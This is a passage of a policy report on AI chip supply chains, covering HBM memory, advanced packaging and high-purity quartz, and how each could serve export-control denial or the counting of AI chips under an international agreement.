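In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula reported that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. They expected CXMT to skip a generation and trail the leaders by three to four years. By October CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, to two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, against roughly 70% at SK Hynix, but gives no source for these figures.

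CXMT can partly compensate for a low yield by using more wafers. At a 25% yield, it needs 2.8 times as many wafers per working stack as it would at 70%, but its three main factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Suppose CXMT used a tenth of their combined capacity for HBM3E. With about 500 dies per wafer and twelve dies per stack, a 25% yield would give about ten working stacks per wafer, or about 3.75 million stacks a year. That would be enough for roughly 470,000 AI chips with eight stacks each, before packaging losses.

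Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. This suggests that something other than wafers is holding CXMT back, most likely stacking equipment, experience, or the time customers need to approve its samples. Ordinary DRAM may also be the better business for now. CXMT became profitable in 2026 amid the memory shortage, and every wafer it moves to HBM at a low yield gives up DRAM it could easily sell.

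Downing's finding also makes the most widely available forecast for 2026 look too high. In February, Grunewald and Akula's best guess, which they called highly uncertain, was that Chinese companies would make about 7 million "dies" of HBM during the year, enough for 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. That conversion works only if "dies" means complete stacks.

The source of Huawei's HBM is less clear. Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025, and Grunewald and Akula thought that either CXMT or Huawei and its partners might make it. Huawei is now shipping memory under its own name, but Downing notes that it has not named the manufacturer. The supply of this memory probably falls well short of Huawei's needs. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked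 some of them to obtain the memory themselves.

### Memory attached to cheap processors

Some of that memory reaches China through a gap in the 2024 rule. The HBM entry exempts packages that combine memory with a processor "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". BIS reasoned that its separate controls on finished AI chips would cover any dangerous combination. But those controls depend on processing power, so neither they nor the HBM entry covers a package with excellent memory and a very weak processor.

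The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a smuggling trade in which HBM leaves the packaging plant attached to processors of little value. Buyers in China keep the memory and throw the processor away. A Shenzhen broker quoted in Stan's summary of the investigation said that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. At that price, the memory for an eight-stack chip costs about $32,000.

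The accounts rest mainly on anonymous dealers. Stan cites the technology site TechRadar's criticism that they include no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. But Grunewald and Akula describe Taiwanese companies that reportedly used much the same method in late 2024 and early 2025. Those companies' revenues later returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis concluded that they had stopped. If the new accounts are right, the trade resumed through other companies.

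The size of the price rise in China suggests that the legal ban is restricting supply. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would keep the price there close to the price elsewhere. The timing of the rise fits a stockpile that was running low. But HBM is scarce everywhere, so part of the rise probably has nothing to do with the ban. A high price also makes smuggling more profitable, and buyers can recover some of the cost by charging more for computing, since their customers lack alternatives.

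An agreement that relied on HBM would need a better definition than the one in the rule. The phrase "dominant function" leaves the exporter to judge what a product is for, and a smuggler can design a product to meet that description. The density formula is also weak because it divides the bandwidth of a stack inside a package by the area of the whole package. Four HBM3 stacks deliver about 3,280 gigabytes a second, so in a package of 2,000 square millimetres their density is 1.6, below the threshold of 2. On a literal reading, memory with enough empty space around it would fall outside the entry even without a processor in the package.

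American rules already contain a simpler test, which is whether a chip package contains HBM. A rule for chip factories that BIS adopted in January 2025 presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the factory can show otherwise, for example by showing that the chip has few enough transistors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the higher transistor limits for 2027 and later apply only if the package contains no HBM. An inspector can check this by examining the package, without judging its purpose.

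An agreement could use the same approach by treating every HBM stack as an accountable item, whatever it is attached to. The maker would record each stack that leaves the plant, and each packaging company would have to show which product it went into. Attaching stacks to a weak processor would then not hide them, because they would be missing from the declared AI chips. This definition would also cover some harmless products, such as certain consumer electronics that BIS says may contain HBM. But AI chips use about 90% of the supply, so the extra paperwork would affect a small part of the market.

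### AI chips without HBM

A state that lacks HBM can build AI chips around other kinds of memory. The fastest is SRAM, which sits directly on the logic die but takes up so much space that a chip can hold only a little. Groq's first chip, designed for running models, had 230 megabytes, so it would take about 300 of them to hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire wafer and fits 44 gigabytes on it, so the same model would need two. These chips can produce text very quickly, but they use far more advanced silicon for each gigabyte of memory. China is also short of advanced logic capacity, so a Chinese company that avoided HBM this way would face that shortage instead.

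Graphics memory is cheaper and widely available. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of it and reads at about 1,800 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100 and about 8,000 for the B300. In the example, the RTX PRO 6000 would produce at most 26 tokens a second, about half as many as the H100 and less than a quarter as many as the B300.

Lacking HBM probably slows a chip less in training than in inference. A chip training a model processes many examples at once, so it does more arithmetic with each number it reads and spends less time waiting for memory. Training still benefits from HBM, and large clusters of slower chips need more power and networking equipment. But many proposed agreements would limit training runs, so a verifier could not assume that a chip without HBM is harmless.

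Custom stacked DRAM, which places memory dies directly on top of the logic die, is the option that could change most. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that CXMT was moving towards such designs and that Chinese companies had made several sample chips. Samsung and SK Hynix are more cautious because they earn most of their profits from high-volume standard memory. Nobody has shown that the new designs can match HBM when running AI models, and their yield in volume production is unknown. CXMT's HBM3E samples in October suggest that it is pursuing both kinds of memory.

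A state denied HBM could still use these alternatives to get AI chips, though worse ones. The alternatives are a more basic problem for counting chips, because a chip with no HBM never appears in the memory makers' records. A verifier would have to find it through its logic die or packaging, and the agreement's definition of an AI chip would have to cover these designs. The limit on "total DRAM bandwidth" in the January 2026 rule is a useful model because it covers graphics memory and custom stacks as well as HBM. SRAM is not DRAM, so it would need its own limit.

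### Results of the five tests

| Test | Evidence | Denial | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | About 90% by value | Strong: little harm to other industries | Strong: few other uses to hide behind |
| Units per chip | Usually five to eight stacks | Little importance | Strong for known models; no use for chips without HBM |
| Number of sites | Three companies with 97% of wafer production, plus CXMT and Huawei's unnamed supplier | Strong: two cooperating governments | Strong outside China, weak inside it |
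| Substitution time against stockpile cover | CXMT only at samples nearly two years after the ban; about 13 million stacks in stock | Moderate: the shortage came late | Domestic production matters only if it is secret |
| Leakage | Volume unknown; about $4,000 per smuggled unit | Tolerable if small | Serious even if small |

HBM is a good input to deny, but the American ban shows that timing matters a great deal. China has needed more than two years to replace it, and the three established makers lose little by obeying the ban, since other customers would buy everything they can produce. But Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory for perhaps a million chips before the ban, so a ban without notice would have had a greater effect. They can now also get HBM in finished chips sold under licence. The ban will become less useful as CXMT's yield improves, and a state that accepts low yields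 could make hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year well before it catches up with SK Hynix.

HBM is a better input to count, at least where the three established makers supply it. They already ship discrete units to a small number of packaging plants, and the 2024 exception shows that exporters can reconcile the stacks they send with those they get back. Counting is harder in China, where CXMT makes HBM from the same kinds of wafers as ordinary DRAM, so a verifier who counted only the wafers entering its factories would learn very little. On the assumptions used above, 1% of CXMT's capacity would supply memory for about 47,000 AI chips a year. If each matched an H100, those chips would fill more than four hidden data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would need to be present where the memory is stacked, and Huawei would have to identify the company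 that makes its memory.

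## Advanced packaging and final test

HBM stacks become part of AI chips only at packaging plants, which permanently join them to logic dies supplied by another company. An inspector at a plant could count AI chips directly instead of inferring their number from an input, such as the number of stacks that HBM makers ship.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is roughly the order of the work. A fab first makes the interposer by giving a plain silicon wafer the same kind of vertical copper wires as an HBM die and adding several layers of fine wiring on top. The interposer usually contains no transistors, so a fab can make it with mid-2000s technology.

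Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer while it is still whole, and attach them with thousands of tiny solder bumps. Resin fills the gaps and protects the bumps. The plant then thins the wafer to expose the vertical wires, adds larger bumps on the back and saws the wafer into separate modules.

Next, the plant solders each module to a substrate, a small, many-layered circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to an ordinary board. A tester then powers up the finished chip, checks that its circuits and memory work, and sorts it by speed and number of usable processing cores. Some chips also run hot for hours, which exposes those likely to fail early.

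Nvidia's B300 uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS packaging, because a single silicon interposer large enough for it is hard to make. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges only where two dies need dense wiring, and resin for the rest of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $17,000 to package this way, compared with $12,000 for the older version. The four leading American designers spent about $8 billion on packaging in 2025, and more than four times as much on the logic and memory being packaged.

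Chips with HBM need this kind of packaging because so many wires connect the memory to the processor. Each stack, up to and including HBM3E, exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines at once. An H100 has five working stacks, so more than 5,000 data lines must cross a gap of a few millimetres, too many for an ordinary substrate. Other companies use different structures, but all of them put a layer or bridge of very fine wiring between the logic and the memory. The chips without HBM described earlier, such as Groq's, can use ordinary packaging, so a count at this step would miss them.

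### Recognising and counting packages

Makers also use CoWoS for some network chips and specialised processors, so an inspector has to tell AI chips apart from other products. The clues are the size of the logic die and the memory beside it. The H100's logic die covers 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, while a phone processor covers roughly 100. Standard HBM stacks measure about 11 by 11 millimetres and sit in rows along the edges of the logic die. An inspector can see this layout before the plant fits a lid, or with an X-ray afterwards. A chip may have more stack sites than working stacks, as with the H100, which has six sites and uses five.

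The layout also determines how many chips a wafer yields. Epoch AI estimates this by arranging the logic dies and memory stacks of each model on an interposer, then fitting as many interposers as possible onto a wafer 300 millimetres across. A rough version of the same exercise, with an interposer of 50 by 36 millimetres for the H100 and 52 by 56 for the B300, gives about 28 H100s or 17 B300s per wafer. The number of chips is then:

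chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

A verifier who knew only the number of wafers could estimate the number of packages only within a wide range. At 130,000 wafers a month, a plant could start about 27 million B300-sized packages a year or 44 million H100-sized ones. Even a verifier who knew the models would need exact records, because a 1% error in the wafer count would hide about 265,000 B300-sized packages a year. If each were only as powerful as an H100, they would fill 26 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

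Counting packages avoids the conversion, because each AI chip has exactly one. The plant already has to handle, test and ship them individually. Inspectors would still need to count unfinished chips, because a plant could otherwise hide finished chips by declaring them as unfinished. Packaging and final test together take about eight weeks, so plants running at 130,000 wafers a month would hold around 240,000 wafers' worth of unfinished chips at any time.

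### Capacity and its spread beyond TSMC

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts. They describe the rate at the end of each year, not the average during it.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |

Epoch AI collected the figures up to 2025. The 2026 figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which reports investors' estimates published in June. Forecasts for 2026 have risen sharply. A year earlier, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, expected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI used a range of 90,000 to 110,000. A verifier who relied on analysts' mid-2025 forecasts would have underestimated TSMC's capacity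 by about a third.

Packaging was the tightest part of the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded. Epoch AI does not track Huawei, Cambricon, Meta or Microsoft, so the remainder includes other AI chips and probably some idle capacity. The unexplained share for all of 2025 was 13%, or roughly 83,000 wafers, enough for 1.4 million to 2.3 million AI chips. TSMC could presumably account for nearly all of these wafers from its own records, but outsiders cannot.

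Advanced packaging is also spreading to other companies. Outside packaging firms will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to estimates relayed by TrendForce. TSMC would then have between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total, well below its 90% share in older figures. ASE of Taiwan, the largest of these firms, takes on overflow work, as does the American company Amkor, which has large plants in South Korea and is building one in Arizona. Intel has its own method, EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges buried in the substrate instead of an interposer, and Samsung packages chips alongside its own logic and memory. Most of this capacity is in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and south-east Asia, so an agreement would need more governments to admit inspectors than it would have in 2023.

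Packages are also getting larger. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC aims for a package with 24 HBM stacks in 2029, three times as many as the B300 has. To make them, TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space at the edges. Pilot production should begin in mid-2027, with mass production in 2028 or 2029, so an agreement that set its limits in wafers a month would become obsolete within a few years.

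### Packaging in China

Chinese companies already package AI chips. The main specialist is SJ Semiconductor, founded in 2014 as a joint venture between SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and JCET, its largest packaging company. In its listing prospectus, SJ Semiconductor reported earning about 85% of mainland China's 2024 revenue from 2.5D packaging, the category that includes CoWoS. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, which has long packaged processors for AMD, offer similar services. The United States added SJ Semiconductor to its Entity List in December 2020, which means suppliers need a licence to send it American goods.

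Equipment is a smaller obstacle for China in advanced packaging than in logic or memory production. Interposer wiring is coarse enough for older lithography machines, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment sells lithography machines made for packaging. Chinese companies also make etching and plating machines. China still imports many of its most precise bonding machines and testers, and American export controls on equipment for through-silicon vias cover some tools that an interposer line needs.

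China lags most clearly in packaging yield. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that industry sources put the packaging yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 75%, close to the 70% that Grunewald and Akula assume and far below TSMC's. At 70%, a plant attempting 100 eight-stack chips would ruin 240 stacks of HBM, which would cost nearly $1 million at the smuggler's price of about $4,000 each. That loss is expensive for a country short of memory, but it does not prevent production. The low yield would also let a Chinese plant falsely declare more good chips as failures than TSMC could, so inspectors would have to see the failed packages and watch the plant destroy them.

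### Film, glass cloth, bonders and testers

Some of the materials and machines that packaging plants use come from even fewer suppliers than packaging itself. The shares below are approximate and cover the whole market for each product, not only the part that goes into AI chips.

| Input | Purpose | Main supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Insulates the wiring layers of the substrate | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 95% |
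| Low-expansion glass cloth | Keeps the substrate flat when it heats up | Nittobo (Japan) | About 90% |
| Thermal bonders for HBM | Stack and join memory dies | Hanmi Semiconductor (South Korea) | About 70% |
| Chip testers | Test dies and finished chips | Advantest (Japan) | Over half |

Ajinomoto, best known for food seasonings, developed its film from the chemistry of amino acids. Substrate makers press sheets of it between layers of copper wiring. Glass cloth forms the core of the substrate. Silicon expands very little when heated, and a substrate that expanded much more would warp and crack the solder joints, so large packages need a special low-expansion glass. Nittobo could not meet demand for this glass in early 2026, and Apple and Qualcomm, which need it for phone processors, had to compete with AI chip designers for supply. Nittobo's main expansion is due to add capacity from 2027.

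Withholding both materials would make it hard for a state to produce large, reliable substrates, but it would also hurt makers of PCs, phones and network equipment. The amount of material used is a poor measure of chip output, because a substrate maker uses more film when it adds layers and more cloth when it makes a larger board. Neither material shows which chip the substrate will carry. Counting finished substrates would work better because makers design each one for a particular chip. Records of substrate deliveries to the packaging plant would give inspectors an independent check on the number of chips the plant started packaging.

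Bonders are also used in packaging, and their suppliers include ASMPT, which has its roots in Hong Kong, and Besi of the Netherlands. Besi leads in machines for hybrid bonding, a bump-free technique that American controls do not cover. A bonder lasts for years and can handle many kinds of chip, so sales show only how much a plant could make.

Testers are more useful to a verifier because they record each chip they test. Suppose the final test takes 15 minutes and a tester handles one chip at a time. Running nonstop, it could test about 35,000 chips a year, so a plant that declared 1 million would need at least 29 testers. Inspectors could compare the testers' logs with the packaging records and investigate any gap. Controlling testers would have limits, because a secret line making 100,000 chips a year would need only three. Its operator could also skip some tests and accept more faulty chips.

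### TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

American regulators began using packaging plants as checkpoints after one of the largest known failures of chip export controls. Huawei has not been able to legally buy advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a logic die that TSMC had made. TSMC had already alerted the US government and stopped supplying the customer whose order matched the die. That customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency equipment maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

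Allen estimated that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies, and SemiAnalysis later estimated about 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so they would be enough for between 1 million and 1.45 million chips before packaging losses. That roughly matches the 1.6 million chips that China's HBM stockpile could supply. Chinese packagers needed only to join the dies and the memory, so Huawei could make AI chips in large numbers even while the controls on both inputs were in force.

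TSMC had relied largely on what its customer told it. A foundry makes a die from the customer's design files, but contracts may prohibit it from analysing those files, and performance is hard to judge from them anyway, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign, but some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful chip, which the foundry would never see.

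### How the foundry rule works

BIS's answer, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, reverses the burden of proof. It covers every logic die made on a 16/14 nm process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional designs that fabs use at those sizes. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a die anywhere in the world, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The exporter needs a licence unless it can overcome this presumption in one of three ways:

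1. **A trusted designer.** BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. It accepts their own statements about how powerful their chips are. It also accepts "authorized" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to extra reporting.
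2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the die itself, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 packaging and testing companies on a BIS list, among them Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025.

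Nobody has to count transistors. BIS defines an approximate count for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, which is about 91 million for TSMC at 7 nm. A die of 600 square millimetres therefore counts as having about 55 billion transistors, and a designer cannot lower the figure by spreading them out. At that density, any single die larger than about 330 square millimetres would exceed 30 billion. Phone processors fall well below this (Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors), while the H100 has 80 billion.

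BIS needed the packagers because the limit applies to the whole package. A cheating designer could split its 600-square-millimetre die into two dies of 300 square millimetres, each with about 27 billion transistors. Each die would be under the limit on its own, but a packager that joined them would have to report 55 billion transistors. If the designer sent the dies to a packager that was not on the list, the presumption would stand and the foundry would need a licence to ship them.

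Many of the approved companies do not package AI chips. Several, such as Ardentec and KESM, mainly test chips for others. BIS selected the companies based on their export-control compliance, their ownership and the kind of trade they do, and it can remove them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are ineligible for either list, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

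The rule also produces a partial count of chips. Every quarter, foundries must report to BIS on the chips they sell to authorized designers, including product names, model numbers where known, and quantities. They must also complete a form that lists warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer that pays too much. But foundries need not send these reports for approved designers, so the count omits Nvidia, Google and AMD, which account for most of the world's AI chips. BIS wrote the rule to catch hidden customers, not to measure total production. An agreement could use the same forms and companies, but would have to end this exemption.

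### Compliance and present status

Outsiders know little about how well companies comply, because the quarterly reports go to BIS, not the public. The clearest evidence dates from when the rules began. Taiwanese and Chinese trade media reported in early 2025 that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would hold back 16 nm and finer dies unless an approved company packaged them. BIS also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List that January. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the Huawei dies. These reports don't show whether anyone has since found another way around the rules.

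The foundry rule's legal status was confusing for much of 2025 and 2026. The rule depends partly on a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips that BIS introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation it adopted the same month. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and stopped enforcing it. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) advised clients that the foundry rule remained in effect. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked BIS to state clearly that the foundry rule still applied, according to an August press release (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). His letter warned that a foundry such as TSMC might conclude that its chips no longer needed a licence, which could allow another case like Sophgo's.

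BIS has also postponed the rule's stricter stage. Authorized designers were to lose their automatic status on 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for approval. Six days earlier, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. Designers that apply keep their status for 180 days while BIS considers their applications. PolicyRisk's summary of the change, *More Time for Techies*, says BIS expects the extension to bring in 75 more applications. BIS would have to vet all of these, and the original approved list had fewer than half as many companies.

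The latest change came with the November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule but keeps and tightens the presumption about advanced dies. Attestations from foundries and approved packagers no longer help designers in China and other countries that need a licence for AI chips, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. These designers can now use only the trusted-designer route. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in south-east Asia and splitting their designs into dies below the limit. The change harms small, honest designers in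 those countries, which had used the packagers' attestations because they lacked approved status, and the South Korean companies that packaged their chips.

The change implies that BIS does not fully trust a transistor count, even from a packager it has vetted. A packager can measure the chip it packages, but it cannot tell whether the customer will later combine several on one board or in one server. This is a serious gap for controls meant to deny access to chips, but it matters less for an agreement that counts computing power, as long as the definition of an AI chip covers smaller chips built to work together.

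### Packaging on the five tests

| Test | Evidence | Denial | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | At least 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 | Strong: little harm to other products | Strong: few other products to hide behind |
| Units per chip | One package per chip | Little importance | Very strong, but misses chips without HBM |
| Number of sites | TSMC dominant, but outside firms are adding 50,000–60,000 wafers a month | Weakening as packagers multiply | Good, if new plants join the inspections |
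| Substitution time against stockpile cover | China already packages AI chips, with yields of about 70–75% | Weak | Strong only with inspectors inside Chinese plants |
| Leakage | 2–2.9 million TSMC dies reached Huawei | Weak once dies and memory have arrived | Serious unless every packager reports |

Packaging is a service, so a state cannot stockpile or smuggle it, but it can stockpile the parts and machines, and that was enough for Huawei. A ban on packaging would therefore add little to the controls on HBM and logic dies. China's packagers also have less to learn than its memory makers do.

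Packaging is the best step in the supply chain for counting AI chips, better even than HBM production, because inspectors would count the chips themselves. The American rule shows that governments can already make foundries and packagers vouch for individual products and report quantities, but it applies only within American jurisdiction. A die from SMIC with memory from CXMT can go to SJ Semiconductor without any report to BIS, and only an agreement that China had joined could put inspectors there. Even then, a small packaging line would be much easier to hide than a leading-edge fab, so the verifier would also have to track shipments of logic dies and HBM stacks to the packaging plants.

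## High-purity quartz

The silicon wafers used to make AI chips start as molten silicon in a quartz crucible, and most of the quartz pure enough for these crucibles comes from around one small town in North Carolina. The American Ceramic Society argues that advanced chip production worldwide would halt within months if the town stopped shipping. But AI chips need very few crucibles, so their production might not stop.

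### Why crucibles must be pure

Pulling a silicon ingot from the melt takes days. During that time, the molten silicon slowly dissolves the inner wall of the quartz crucible, so impurities in the quartz pass into the melt and some end up in the ingot.

Different impurities cause different problems. Iron and copper let current leak through finished transistors. Sodium and potassium soften the crucible's glass and help it crystallise. Flakes of crystallised quartz can then break off, hit the growing ingot and spoil its structure. Hydroxyl (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, usually left by water in the rock) breaks links in the glass's network of silicon and oxygen, so a crucible with too much of it sags at the temperatures needed to melt silicon.

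*Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities, or 99.99% purity. The best products have less than 10 parts per million, or 99.999% purity.

The inner layer of a crucible, a few millimetres thick, touches the molten silicon and has to be much purer than the outer layer. The outer layer provides strength and spreads the heat, and ordinary high-purity quartz is enough for it. Solar cells tolerate more contamination than chips do, but solar manufacturers pull several ingots from each crucible, so they also want a good inner layer. Chipmakers use quartz in furnace tubes and wafer holders too, but these parts never touch molten silicon, so a company that can make them cannot necessarily make the inner layer of a crucible.

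### Spruce Pine

Quartz is one of the most common minerals, but it usually forms around water, which carries impurities. According to the American Ceramic Society, the rock around Spruce Pine melted up to 15 miles underground about 350 million years ago, where there was almost no water. It then cooled over roughly 100 million years, long enough for large, orderly crystals to grow. Miners dig up the rock for its feldspar and mica as well. They crush, wash and sort it to separate the quartz, then purify the quartz with chemicals and heat.

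The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine supplies 70% to 90% of the world's crucible quartz, while Bloomberg's *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine* (2025) cites a figure above 80% for all commercial high-purity quartz. Goodin found no figures for world production, so neither estimate can be very precise.

Two foreign-owned companies mine the quartz. Sibelco is Belgian, and The Quartz Corp, which purifies its quartz in Norway, belongs to the French company Imerys and the Norwegian company Norsk Mineral. The US government could stop exports from American soil, but it would have less control over quartz already in Norway. The consulting firm BRG argues in *When the Chips Are Down* that no single government can cut off the supply, because the supply chain depends on foreign owners, crucible makers and wafer producers.

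### Hurricane Helene

Both companies stopped work on 26 September 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm cut the power and destroyed roads around the town. Sibelco told reporters that its mine had suffered only minor damage and that its finished stock was safe, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. It restarted production and shipments on 10 October. The Quartz Corp took longer, and its restart date was still unclear on 11 October, according to *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) by Project Blue, a research firm that covers critical minerals.

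Stocks covered the gap in supply. The Quartz Corp (2024) told customers that it had plenty of unpurified quartz in Norway and safety stocks of finished products, and that companies further down the supply chain had their own stocks. It expected no "critical situation" in the short or medium term. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and the German chipmaker Infineon also expected no significant disruption. None of these companies published the size of its stocks, and crucible and wafer makers disclosed little about theirs.

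The shutdown barely affected wafer output. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, counted shipments of 3,214 million square inches in the third quarter of 2024, which ended four days after the shutdown. Shipments were 10% lower in the first quarter of 2025, but they also fell by about 5% at the start of 2026, when there was no storm. By the second quarter of 2025 they had passed the pre-storm level. For 2025 as a whole, SEMI (2026) reported that shipments rose 5.8% while revenue fell 1.2%, so the average price per square inch fell by about 7%, whereas a wafer shortage would have raised it. Goodin estimates that the top price for American high-purity quartz also fell, from $17,000 a tonne in 2024 to $12,000 in 2025.

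The hurricane was a mild test of the supply chain because Sibelco was shut for only two weeks and solar companies were already buying less quartz, which left more for chipmakers. Sibelco (2026) described its quartz business as still recovering from the storm during 2025. The episode shows that stocks in the chain can cover at least a few weeks, but it is weak evidence of whether they would last through a ban of a year or more.

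### Chinese substitutes

China has been looking for its own quartz for years. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, its Ministry of Natural Resources made high-purity quartz an official mineral category and announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang, which geologists had found in December 2020 and October 2021. Goodin puts the reserves at more than 35 million tonnes, hundreds of times annual US production.

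The obstacle is purity, not quantity. Pilot production reached 99.995% to 99.998% purity, or 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 in the best quartz from Spruce Pine. Project Blue's *China strategically lists HPQ ore as 174th mineral resource type* (2025) notes that Chinese crucible makers still used Spruce Pine quartz for the inner layer. In June 2026, *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China’s self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) reported another discovery, this one in Tibet. The earlier discoveries were still at the pilot stage after more than three years, so the Tibetan one is unlikely to matter soon.

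Chinese companies have done better with furnace parts. *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that Jiangsu Pacific Quartz supplies the toolmakers Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and that a Chinese memory maker, probably CXMT, had approved its products. But these products are used only after the wafer has been made. Tom's Hardware found only three significant sources of quartz for semiconductor crucibles: Sibelco, The Quartz Corp and, in modest volumes, Russian Quartz.

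Synthetic quartz would avoid the need for a good deposit. China's main state chip fund has put 100 million yuan (about $14 million) into Nantong Crystal, a synthetic quartz maker, for a 25% stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *The world is overly reliant on one US-located mine*. Yicai Global's *China’s Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan to Boost Domestic High-Purity Quartz* (2026) describes a larger project. Grandit plans a plant in Zhejiang province that would make 2,220 tonnes of semiconductor quartz materials a year with technology from the British company Heraeus Conamic UK. The first phase, of 720 tonnes, should open by around the start of 2029. Grandit describes the output only as materials for chip manufacturing, so it may not be suitable for crucibles.

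On this evidence, China would need several years to replace Spruce Pine quartz in the inner layer. Withholding it would therefore be an effective form of denial if AI chips used much quartz.

### How many crucibles AI chips need

AI chips use silicon wafers in three places: the logic die, the HBM and the interposer.

- **Logic.** Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers used about 12% of 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, or about 0.4 million. Its more detailed *Methodology* gives a lower share of a larger total, which comes to almost the same number.
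- **Interposers.** The same companies used about 0.55 million CoWoS wafers. Newer packages use less silicon in the interposer, so this figure is somewhat too high.
- **HBM.** In 2024 TrendForce forecast capacity of about 270,000 wafers a month across the three makers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. That is about 3.3 million a year. Another forecast, which TrendForce relayed from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, was 540,000 a month by the end of 2025, or 6.5 million a year.

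World output for 2025 was 12,973 million square inches. A 300-millimetre wafer covers 109.6 square inches, so:

12,973 million ÷ 109.6 ≈ 118 million wafers

This includes smaller wafers, converted by area, but leaves out solar cells.

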